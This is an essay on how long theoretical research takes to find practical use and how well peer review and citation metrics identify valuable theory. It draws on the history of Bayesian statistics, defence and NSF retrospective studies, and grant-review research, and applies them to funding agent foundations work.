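The frequentists also disagreed among themselves while Savage was writing. Suppose a scientist tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads. Ronald Fisher would calculate how often a fair coin gives at least 9 heads, which is 7.3% of the time, and would take a small enough figure as evidence against fairness. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule, fixed in advance, that rejects a fair coin at most, say, 5% of the time and detects unfair coins as often as possible. Neyman called following such rules "inductive behaviour". Fisher objected that science has no costs to put into a decision rule. In Savage's summary, reproduced in MacTutor's *Leonard J Savage*, the objection is that methods fit for economic problems do not suit the search for truth for its own sake.

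Bayesians rejected both approaches. Suppose the scientist had planned to toss the coin until the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss. The tosses are the same, but a fair coin gives at least 9 heads before the third tail only 3.3% of the time. With a 5% threshold, the verdict therefore depends on the scientist's plan. For a Bayesian the plan is irrelevant, because any given coin was equally likely to produce that exact sequence under either plan. This is an instance of the likelihood principle, and Giocoli quotes Savage saying that only this principle made him take Bayesian statistics seriously. By the time of his lecture *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice* (1962), Savage was recruiting statisticians to a "movement" and said that his attitude had changed materially since the book.

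The Bayesians did not win the argument either. In *A Note on Metastatistics*, the statistician Lucien Le Cam complained that their theory "blends in the same barrel all forms of uncertainty" and argued that nobody could hold the Bayesian view consistently.

Statistical methods spread despite disputes about their foundations. Savage wrote in 1954 that disagreement about what probability is had seldom been so complete since the Tower of Babel, yet frequentist methods were widely used in science, industry and commerce. He rejected what he called "naive first-things-firstism" and thought that the foundations are the most controversial part of many sciences, including physics and mathematics, and that common sense usually prevents serious mistakes in practice.

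Statistics therefore shows that a field can be useful before its members agree on its foundations. But it had advantages that many young fields lack. Almost everyone accepted the same mathematical rules for probability. Savage wondered whether everyday practice was calm because one school dominated and its members largely agreed with each other. Users could often check a method against something outside the theory, such as whether a batch of shells that had passed the test later fired properly. Researchers in agent foundations can also expect to do useful work before they agree on what an agent is, but they have few such ways to check whether their work is useful.

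Wide use also does not prove that the methods are sound. If Savage's later view was right, scientists had relied for decades on methods that worked only roughly and by luck.

### Decision analysis

Bayesian theory reached practice most quickly through Harvard Business School. Robert Schlaifer, a historian by training, had to teach statistics there and concluded that the standard textbooks did not help managers make decisions. According to his colleague Howard Raiffa, whom Giocoli quotes, Schlaifer "threw away the books and invented Bayesian decision theory from scratch". He published his version in 1959.

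Suppose a firm can launch a product that will gain $500,000 if demand is high and lose $300,000 if it is low. The manager thinks high demand has a 40% chance, so launching is worth 0.4 × 500,000 − 0.6 × 300,000 = $20,000 on average. A market survey would cost $30,000 and predict demand correctly 80% of the time, whether demand is high or low. If the firm launches only after a favourable survey, it launches into high demand with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and into low demand with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The average gain is then 0.32 × 500,000 − 0.12 × 300,000 = $124,000, or $94,000 after paying for the survey, so the firm should buy it. A frequentist could not do this calculation, because the 40% is only the manager's opinion.

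Raiffa drew such problems as trees, with branches for choices and for chance events. He and Schlaifer published a textbook in 1961, and by the mid-1960s hundreds of Harvard students a year had to take Schlaifer's course. Raiffa also ran an 11-month programme for 40 management teachers, three of whom later became deans of leading business schools.

Savage deserves only part of the credit for decision analysis, since he confirmed that Schlaifer had worked wholly independently of him. Raiffa, though, described an "almost religious conversion" after reading one of Savage's axioms in a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff. Managers would probably have had some form of decision analysis without the axioms, but the axioms gave Raiffa a reason to devote his career to it.

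### Waiting for an algorithm

Bayesian methods took much longer to reach scientists with large sets of data. To update a probability distribution over unknown quantities $\theta$ on data $y$, one calculates

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(y \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The top line is usually easy to calculate, but the integral underneath covers every possible combination of the unknowns. Ten unknowns with only 20 values each have about ten trillion combinations. In the 1960s Bayesians mostly avoided the problem by choosing starting probabilities that gave the integral a simple formula, whether or not those probabilities matched anyone's opinion.

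Physicists at Los Alamos had already published a way round it in 1953, a year before Savage's book. As Martin, Frazier and Robert (2020), in *Computing Bayes*, point out, Nicholas Metropolis and his co-authors were solving a problem about interacting particles that had nothing to do with Bayesian statistics. In Bayesian terms, their algorithm starts at some value of $\theta$ and proposes a random step to a nearby value $\theta'$. It then calculates

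$$r = \frac{p(y \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)},$$

takes the step if $r$ is at least 1, and otherwise takes it with probability $r$. After many steps, the share of time it has spent near each value approximates that value's probability. The difficult integral is the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so it cancels and nobody has to compute it.

Mainstream statisticians took up Markov chain Monte Carlo methods only after Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published a paper on them in 1990. Robert and Casella (2011), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, attribute part of the delay to slow computers. In 1953 a run of fewer than a hundred rounds of steps took four to five hours, and real problems need thousands. But they think all the pieces were in place by the mid-1980s. W. K. Hastings had generalised the 1953 algorithm in a leading statistics journal in 1970.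 Nobody noticed that his paper also contained an early form of Gibbs sampling, the variant that Gelfand and Smith made famous, which updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Julian Besag came close to the same idea in 1975 but wrote that it was unlikely to be much help outside a narrow class of problems.

Experts were also optimistic about a different method, numerical integration. *From EM to Data Augmentation* (2011) records that Smith and his colleagues surveyed the available tools in 1985 and concluded that improved numerical integration was "now making Bayesian analysis practical for a wide range of problems". Two years later Martin Tanner and Wing Wong published nearly everything in Gelfand and Smith's 1990 paper, but readers took their work to be about missing data. Gelfand and Smith succeeded because they and their co-authors showed, in one application after another,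 that the sampling method was general and easy to use. Robert and Casella, who were in the audience when Smith first presented it in 1989, remember the shock in the room. Free-standing software was available by 1991.

So the wait for cheap computing explains most of the delay, but probably not the last five years or so. Bayesians still do not dominate statistics, and in 2011 Giocoli described their approach as still a minority one.

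### The view from 1960

An evaluator in 1960 could easily have confirmed that the theorems were correct. They could also have seen that the second half of Savage's book did not do what he had promised, because he admits this in the text for each method in turn, although he did not publicly call the minimax approach a failure until 1961. Allais's example had been in print for seven years, but nobody had yet tested it in a rigorous experiment. An afternoon's experiment with a few dozen students would have been enough to show that a large minority of people violate the independence axiom.

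The evidence that the theory was useful was stronger than the debate suggested. Wald's sequential test had proved useful during the war, and Schlaifer's book was a year old. The evaluator could reasonably have forecast that the theory would soon help people with decisions that involve a few uncertain quantities. For larger problems, the evaluator could have identified computing the integral as the obstacle, but would have had to read a journal of chemical physics to find the algorithm that eventually overcame it.

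A 1957 survey by Duncan Luce and Raiffa would also have shown them several rival rules for choice under uncertainty, each with its own axioms. The mathematics did not show that economists would settle on Savage's. But keeping the question open cost little. Savage had written his book in about four years on a university post, some naval research money and two fellowships, and one wartime improvement in testing shells was probably worth more than all that funding.

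## How long does theory take to reach use, and how much never does?

The application lag is the time between a theoretical result and its first substantial practical use. The US military was using Abraham Wald's sequential test within months of the result, while Robert Gallager's codes had their first big application more than forty years later. A funder would like to know which lag is more typical and how many theories are never used. Several groups have tried to measure the lag, but far fewer have tried to count the unused theories, because they leave little trace.

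### Two studies that disagreed

In 1965 the US Defense Department began a study of what its research spending had contributed to its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and two sea mines, and compared them with the older systems they replaced. The teams then traced the new technology back to "events", each a new idea plus the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, covers 710 events. The teams had about three months per system, and a longer search might have found two or three times as many events.

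In 61% of the events, researchers were working towards the needs of a specific system. Basic research on an assigned problem reached a weapon about nine years after the idea, whereas some undirected basic research, done only to extend knowledge, took 20 years or more. Undirected basic research was also rare, accounting for 0.3% of events according to a widely read 1967 summary.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in the United States, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES examined the history of five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). It concluded that all five originated in research with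 no application in mind. A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine that compares the two studies reports that such research made up about 70% of the events TRACES identified and peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The research behind ferrites goes back to crystal chemistry in 1895, more than half a century before their first commercial use in computers.

The two groups reached opposite conclusions mainly because they counted differently. The Defense Department's teams included only work done after 1945, so for a missile designed in 1960 they would have missed any theory that took more than 15 years to reach it. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. They chose new inventions, which probably owe more to recent science than the next model of an existing missile does. They also stopped counting once the invention existed, which left out most of the later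 engineering, and each of their teams classified its own events without detailed rules. Both sponsors had an interest in the answer, which probably contributed to the disagreement.

The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the Defense Department's cut-off. If it had excluded much important older work, we might expect many events just after 1945, but events become rarer closer to that date, so the teams seem to have caught most of what there was. However, the teams looked only for knowledge that the older weapons had not used, and those weapons already used most of the older science. Every missile depends on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which the teams did not count. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this, and suggested that undirected research is useful largely through what engineers learn as students.

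Counting events also treats them as equally important. The invention of the transistor was one of the few that the Defense Department's teams credited to basic science. Another group of events, which many of the weapons relied on, was work that led to information theory and to the theory of filters, which separate signals from noise. No spacecraft carried an error-correcting code until 1968, but other parts of information theory found uses sooner, so anyone who quotes a lag for the theory should specify which part they mean.

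A more serious limitation for a funder is that the researchers in both studies started from successful technologies and worked backwards. The Defense Department's report acknowledges that it covers only research whose results were used. A team that traced 50 events to university mathematics would have found the same 50 whether mathematicians had worked on 100 projects or 10,000, so the count can't show how likely a new project is to be used.

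### Starting from the research

Other researchers have started from the research and looked forward. In 1990 the economist James Adams counted scientific papers going back to the early twentieth century, weighted them by how many scientists of each kind an industry employed, and compared the totals with later productivity growth in US manufacturing. The effect on productivity appeared after roughly 20 years. His method has the big advantage of including papers that led nowhere, but he was comparing slow trends while many other things in the economy were changing.

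In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million papers. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, 2 if a paper at distance 1 cites it, and so on. About 80% of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent, typically at a distance of two to four, and mathematics was among the most distant fields. But 80% is much too high an estimate of how much research finds a use, because it leaves out papers that were never cited, and because a paper can be three citations away from a patent without having made any difference to it.

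Some papers also go almost unnoticed for decades. In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for such cases. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citation count in its first year to the count in its most-cited year, and measured how far the actual yearly counts fell below that line. They found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and those recognized very late. One of the most delayed was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which researchers began citing heavily only around 2000. But statisticians had used the method, now called principal component analysis, for most of the twentieth century without citing Pearson, so the delay in citations greatly overstates the delay in use.

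### Eight theories that found a use

The histories of computing, coding, cryptography and statistics give a smaller sample, but one in which we can see what caused the delay.

| Result | Date | First substantial use | Lag | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's definition of computation | 1936 | General-purpose computers, late 1940s | About 12 years | Electronic hardware |
| Wald's sequential test | 1943 | Wartime testing | Months | Nothing |
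| Shannon's theorem on noisy channels | 1948 | Pioneer 9, 1968 | 20 years | Codes that a machine could decode; a suitable channel |
| Savage's Bayesian theory | 1954 | Data with many unknowns, about 1990 | 36 years | Computing power; awareness of a known algorithm |
| Gallager's codes | 1960 | Satellite television, about 2005 | 45 years | Computing power, and later attention |
| RSA encryption | 1977 | Web browsers, mid-1990s | About 18 years | Demand from online commerce |
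| Goldwasser and Micali's definition of security | 1982 | Encryption standards, late 1990s | About 16 years | Efficient schemes that met it |
| Ajtai's theorem on lattices | 1996 | US encryption standards, 2024 | 28 years | Compact schemes; worry about quantum computers |

The median is about 19 years, which is close to Adams's figure. The agreement doesn't mean much, though, because these are famous cases and several of the dates are debatable. For example, if we say Shannon's theorem wasn't used until engineers got close to the limit, its lag is 45 years.

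The last column is probably more useful than the lags. Theorists could work on some of the missing pieces themselves, such as decodable codes and compact encryption schemes, but could do very little about slow computers or the absence of an internet. A long period without applications is therefore more worrying when the missing piece is a construction that theorists have been looking for all along than when everyone is waiting for hardware. Wald's test had the shortest lag, and he devised it in response to a naval officer's complaint. This fits the Defense Department's finding that research on assigned problems reached weapons sooner.

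All eight theories found a use, because that is how they got into the table. It can't tell us how often theories do.

### The forgotten theories

This problem came up in a dispute about agent foundations. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) explained why he works on mathematics instead of running experiments. He took the theory of computation as his model, as in his dialogue with Elizabeth. An anonymous commenter objected that such comparisons involve "a huge selection effect", because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter expected the vast majority of pure mathematics never to have a practical application. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise, since nobody has found neat definitions for many other intuitive ideas.

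The commenter is right about the selection effect, but gives no count of failures. Pure mathematics is also a questionable comparison, because most pure mathematicians are not trying to be useful, whereas Shannon and Wald were. A theorist's aims are not always clear, though. Altair, who said he was not very confident about it, described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Other participants replied that Turing had designed his machine to settle a problem in pure mathematics.

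Another participant, Mateusz Bagiński, pointed out that a theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or it might be more like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. A base rate is useful only if it comes from comparable fields, and nobody knows which of these fields is the right comparison.

A commenter called aysja instead replied that relativity, information theory, Turing machines and several of Galileo's concepts came largely from philosophical or mathematical thinking, and that they account for a large share of all scientific progress. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too. On this view, the failure rate alone is a bad reason to reject an approach, because it doesn't measure how much the successes are worth.

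A rare success can pay for many failed programmes. Suppose, for illustration, that one theoretical programme in 100 finds a substantial use, each programme costs $5 million, and a success is worth $2 billion. A hundred programmes would then cost $500 million and return $2 billion on average, even though 99% of them fail. But a funder who can afford only ten has about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of getting nothing. The value of a success is also easy to exaggerate, because we should count only what the theory added to what people would have done without it. Robert Schlaifer, for example, worked out Bayesian decision theory without Savage.

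The anonymous commenter had a better argument than the one about base rates. When researchers discard a hypothesis after an experiment, they do so because the results contradicted it, which is how the method is supposed to work. Theorists who can't think of a relevant experiment may go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely. If that's right, the main trouble with untested theory is that its failures are hard to notice, and a high failure rate does much more harm when nobody can tell which programmes to stop.

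In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, Altair answered that he had ruled out experiments for his current work, but not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and would look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims. After a little over three years he did not yet have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable position for a theorist, but it makes things difficult for a funder, because someone whose theory will never be ready would say the same.

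### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory is one of the few failures that many people remember, because it was famous first. In a 1972 book, the French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle into the lowest nearby point of a landscape while the landscape slowly changes shape. A simple case is a ball resting in a valley of

$$V(x) = x^4 + ax^2 + bx,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are quantities that we control. The landscape has two valleys when $8a^3 + 27b^2 < 0$ and one otherwise. Fix $a$ at −3 and slowly raise $b$ from −4. The ball sits in the right-hand valley until $b$ reaches about 2.8, when that valley disappears and the ball rolls suddenly to the left. If we lower $b$ again, the ball does not jump back until about −2.8. Thom's classification implies that, under fairly general conditions, sudden changes of this sort take one of only seven basic forms if there are at most four control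 quantities.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman and others applied catastrophe theory to many subjects, including prison riots and stock market crashes. In Zeeman's best-known example, the control variables are a dog's rage and fear, and a dog that feels a lot of both may switch abruptly from attacking to running away. Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler argued in 1977 that such models relied on far-fetched assumptions and on quantities nobody could measure. Most of the social science applications fell out of use over the following years.

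The programme mostly failed as a general account of sudden change in living things and societies, but its mathematics was sound and became part of singularity theory. Physicists use it to describe the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool. A funder who asked in 1976 how the theory was being applied would have received a long list, so applications count as evidence only if somebody has checked that the theory contributes something to them.

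### When papers accumulate and understanding does not

Programmes can also fail without anyone stopping them. *Intellectual inflation* (Anta, 2025) describes periods in which a field's output grows a lot, but its theories and models become no more accurate or coherent, and researchers gain no successful predictions, explanations or solved problems. This resembles the toy case in which a group kept publishing new versions of its theorem about rocks.

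Anta's example is the use of information theory in evolutionary biology, part of the bandwagon Shannon had complained about. In 1961 Motoo Kimura described natural selection as a process that accumulates genetic information, measured in bits. Anta found 848 publications in this area from 1961 to 2023 with at least ten citations each, and the number per year rose steeply until 2016. He then compared influential descriptions of evolution from different decades. He judges that Christoph Adami's, from 2012, is no more precise than Kimura's, and that each major framework started from scratch. He also finds no successful predictions that depend on the informational part of the models. The field did give biologists some useful statistical tools, such as those for reconstructing family trees of species.

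Anta applies the same test to a branch of physics that describes systems out of equilibrium by imagining a huge collection, or ensemble, of copies of each system in different states. This field also grew quickly, with 755 publications from 1938 to 2023, but Anta concludes that it was not inflationary. Physicists made the ensemble idea mathematically precise, and since the late 1990s they have used it to make predictions that experiments confirmed. One is Jarzynski's equality, published in 1997, which relates the work done on a small system during a fast process to a property that physicists could previously measure only in slow processes.

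The contrast is useful, but the method has weaknesses. Anta notes that the number of biology papers fell after 2016, which partly answers the objection that all of science was publishing more. But he counted only papers with at least ten citations, and recent papers have had less time to collect them, so at least some of the decline is probably an artefact of that cutoff. He judges the quality of the ideas from a handful of quotations and from expert opinion. A biologist who values the statistical tools could reasonably call the programme a modest success.

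The physics case should make evaluators cautious about timing. By Anta's own account, many of the most important confirmed predictions came about sixty years after the start of the period he considers. Someone applying the test in 1990 would have had a weaker case for the field and had to rely more on whether its concepts had improved.

### Programmes that have no use yet

Catastrophe theory was tried in the social sciences and mostly failed there. A programme that has had no application so far is different, because we have not yet observed its outcome. Medical statisticians face the same situation when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They call these cases censored, and have methods that use the fact that a patient survived at least five years without assuming a date of death.

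People who study research often ignore that programmes which haven't yet found a use may still find one. Suppose ten programmes began in 2006, and by 2026 three had found a use, after 5, 12 and 19 years. The average lag so far is 12 years and the success rate is 30%. Any later success would raise the success rate, and also the average lag, because it would have taken more than 20 years. Leaving out the other seven programmes makes theory look faster than it is, and counting them all as failures makes it look less useful than it is.

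How much should a long silence lower our confidence? Let $p$ be the chance, when a programme starts, that anyone will ever make substantial use of it, and let $S(t)$ be the share of eventually useful programmes that still have no use after $t$ years. By Bayes's rule, the chance of eventual use after $t$ silent years is

$$\frac{p\,S(t)}{p\,S(t) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of programmes eventually prove useful ($p = 20\%$). Of these, 20% are first used in the first decade, 30% in the second, 15% in the third and 35% later, so $S(10) = 0.8$ and $S(20) = 0.5$. After 10 years without use, a programme's chance of eventual use is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8), or about 17%. After 20 years it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.8), or about 11%.

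A funder with a deadline needs a different number, which is the chance of use in the next ten years:

| Silent years so far | Chance of eventual use | Chance of use in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 17% | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 3% |

At the start, the chance of use within the next ten years is 20% of 20%, or 4%. After ten years without use, it is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.96, or about 6%. The chance rises, even though the programme is now less likely to succeed eventually, because theories in this example are more likely to come into use in their second decade than in their first.

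The results depend heavily on the assumed lags. If 80% of useful programmes were applied within ten years, as might happen in a field close to engineering, ten years without an application would cut the chance of eventual use from 20% to about 5%. Demanding applications after a decade makes much more sense in such a field. We also know the lags only for theories that have already been applied, which leaves out the very slow ones, so $S(t)$ may fall more slowly than the historical cases suggest. In that case, years without an application would be even weaker evidence against eventual use.

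The starting figure of 20% matters at least as much, and it has the least evidence behind it. With the original lags, a programme that started with a 50% chance would still have a one-in-three chance after 20 years without a useful application, while one that started at 2% would have a 1% chance. Two evaluators who begin that far apart will still be far apart after those 20 years, unless they have evidence other than applications.

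## How well do expert reviewers and citations identify valuable theory?

Evaluators who initially disagree about a theory's prospects need evidence other than applications to reach agreement. Funders mostly use expert reviews and citation counts. Both are proxy indicators, which people can observe now and hope will track a value they can't observe yet. Most research on how well they work comes from biomedicine, much of it about grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so we also have to ask which findings apply to theory.

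### Do good scores lead to good results?

NIH committees give each proposal a percentile score, with 0 the best, and the agency mostly funds proposals in that order. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers and citations that followed. They compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The reviewers apparently noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

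*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. The scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less cited half just 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

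The two results are compatible. Among the grants that Fang and his co-authors kept, each percentile point went with 9.6 citations, so grants ten points apart differed by almost 100 citations on average. But the standard deviation of the scores was only 5.6 points, which corresponds to about 54 citations, while the standard deviation of the citations themselves was about 600. The share of the variation that scores explain is therefore roughly

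$$\left(\frac{54}{600}\right)^2 \approx 0.8\%.$$

Averages over thousands of grants differ clearly, although the outcome of any one grant is almost unpredictable. Excluding proposals with scores above 20 also weakens the correlation, because the remaining proposals are more alike.

Fang and colleagues suspect that even this weak correlation is partly an artefact, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective. These trends could affect their own figures, but not Li and Agha's comparison of grants from the same year.

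An agency that funds thousands of projects should want a 15% gain in the average, but a score that picks the better grant 54% of the time is very little help to a funder judging one theoretical programme. Neither analysis covers rejected proposals, and both measure success by publications and citations, which may be poor measures of a theory's value.

### How much do reviewers agree?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications under a copy of NIH's procedure, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Elizabeth Pier explains in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

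However, all these proposals were fairly good. NIH had funded some of them at once and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. When quality varies this little, reliability estimates will often be zero even if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, as *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) notes. But in another experiment, 412 scientists assessed 48 proposals, half of which NIH had turned down, and still agreed little. The narrow range therefore probably explains only part of the low agreement.

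The largest recent study covers more than medicine. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, began with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including the national research council. They estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. At three of the funders it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If one review has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ reviews has reliability

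$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.5, and it takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. A small theoretical field may not have nine qualified people who aren't applicants. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of individual quirks on the average, but not the effect of a mistaken premise they all share.

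Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it doesn't make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, because another panel might have reached a different view.

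Some results are more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among experts on a large set of European Union proposals, even before the experts met. Reviewers may also be better at rejecting weak work than at ranking strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top ones. However, much of that gap could arise simply because top scores are less common. If a quarter of all scores were top scores and reviewers scored at random, they would agree on 75% of the poorer applications and 25% of the top ones.

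Agreement is also low outside medicine. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed least about mathematics and natural science and most about the humanities, as we'd expect if shared standards help people agree. But Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because an Austrian study of 23,414 ratings had found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. So we can't say with much confidence whether reviewers of pre-paradigmatic theory would agree more or less than reviewers in other fields.

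### Novel work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a US medical school as an experiment. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 short proposals about endocrine disease, and hid the applicants' names. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those whose work was most distant. Because the assignment was random, the distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and think that close experts notice more flaws.

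Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers marked down the most novel proposals, though a little novelty helped. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After many adjustments for the applicant and the topic, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. This result is much less secure than the one about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimate shrinks to about a quarter of a point without the adjustments, a difference that could easily be chance. They also concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average.

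There is better evidence that recognition comes late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 papers published in 2001, across all disciplines, for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals that had little in common. The most novel 1% had 40% higher odds than ordinary papers of ending up among the most cited 1% in their field, but were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in the first three years. Much of the later recognition came from other fields. A funder who decides on renewal after three years by counting citations within the field would miss these papers.

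Novel papers were still unlikely to become hits. If 1% of ordinary papers become hits, 40% higher odds would mean that about 1.4% of novel papers do. The measure also suits theory poorly, because a paper that introduces a new concept but cites the usual journals would not count as novel.

### What citations count in a theoretical field

*Citations versus expert opinions* (Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues, 2020) compares expert judgement with citation counts in mathematics. From 1995 to 2006, the editors of *Mathematical Reviews*, with advice from distinguished mathematicians, picked out especially important articles soon after publication. Smolinsky and his co-authors found 734 of these articles in a citation database. Only 122 had more than 100 citations, which put them in the top 1% of mathematics papers. The correlation between being picked by the editors and being in the top 1% was at most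 0.11, a relationship the researchers call negligible.

That is too strong. If the experts' choices had nothing to do with citations, we would expect about seven of the 734 papers to be in the top 1% by citations, but 122 were, about 17 times as many. Correlations between two rare properties are often small even when one makes the other far more likely. The data support the more modest conclusion that selecting the top 1% by citations would miss about five out of six of the papers that experts singled out.

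One reason is that mathematicians cite for few purposes. Smolinsky and colleagues explain that they mainly cite lesser-known theorems their proofs need, and works that help persuade readers that the problem is interesting. They seldom cite a paper to dispute it. A citation is therefore some evidence that another mathematician found a result useful, but little evidence that either paper bears on the question the programme exists to answer.

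Citation counts become nearly worthless when a field is small and its members mostly cite one another. Suppose a dozen people together publish ten papers a year, and each paper cites everything the group has published so far. After twelve years, every paper from the first year, good or bad, has at least 110 citations. That is enough for the top 1% of mathematics in the data above, even if nobody outside the group has read the paper.

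The disruption index is meant to detect papers that replace earlier ideas instead of adding to them. Let $N_i$ be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite its references but not the paper. Then

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

The index $D$ is near 1 if later papers cite the paper but not the earlier work it builds on, and near −1 if they cite both. In the small group that cites everything, $D$ is −1 for every paper that builds only on the group's earlier work, provided nobody outside the group cites the paper or that earlier work. If the members then stop citing their oldest papers to save space, the scores rise without any new ideas.

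Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers count towards its score, if two cite it without its references and one cites it with them. They reanalysed data that others had used to link disruption to young scientists, and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of disruptive papers. The ten highest-ranking countries had an average of 2,608 authors each, compared with 40,348 for the ten lowest. The correlation with number of authors across all countries was weak (about −0.2), but the pattern is still a good reason to distrust high scores in small fields.

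*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) suggests that the index may also depend mostly on a single comparison, between a paper and its most cited reference. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), which defends the index, uses a version that counts citations for only five years, a short time for judging a theory that may not be used for twenty.

In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight versions of the disruption index on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often each version ranked a randomly chosen prizewinning or otherwise honoured paper above a randomly chosen other paper. On average, the original index did this 47% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and the best version did it 88% of the time. Plain citation counts did it 95% of the time, and adding a disruption index to them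 hardly ever improved the result.

This does not mean that citations can identify valuable theory early, because Zhou and colleagues used citations accumulated up to 2020, some of which probably resulted from the prizes. Citations did worst in the category closest to theory, the 35 papers connected with the Turing Award in computer science, where they succeeded 83% of the time.

### AI systems as reviewers

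A funder short of reviewers could try using AI systems. The obvious test of such a system is to compare its scores with those of human reviewers, but *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that disagreement among the humans limits how well any system can do on this test. If two reviewers' scores for the same proposals have a correlation of $\rho$, then under the usual statistical assumptions, a system that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible reviewers would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with a single review, which is only 0.5 if $\rho = 0.25$.

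Such a system would also have learned whatever biases the reviewers share, so agreement with them is the wrong target for theory. Testing it on old proposals with known outcomes is also flawed, because a model trained on accounts of Shannon's success can't judge his 1948 paper as a referee of the time would have. A fairer test would use new material with known faults, such as definitions with a deliberate loophole.

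### Who is an expert without a paradigm?

In the medical school experiment, librarians described every proposal and every reviewer's publications with the same official list of 26,579 terms, which made it easy to calculate how far each reviewer's work was from a proposal's topic. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such list, and its schools of thought may not agree on which subject a paper belongs to.

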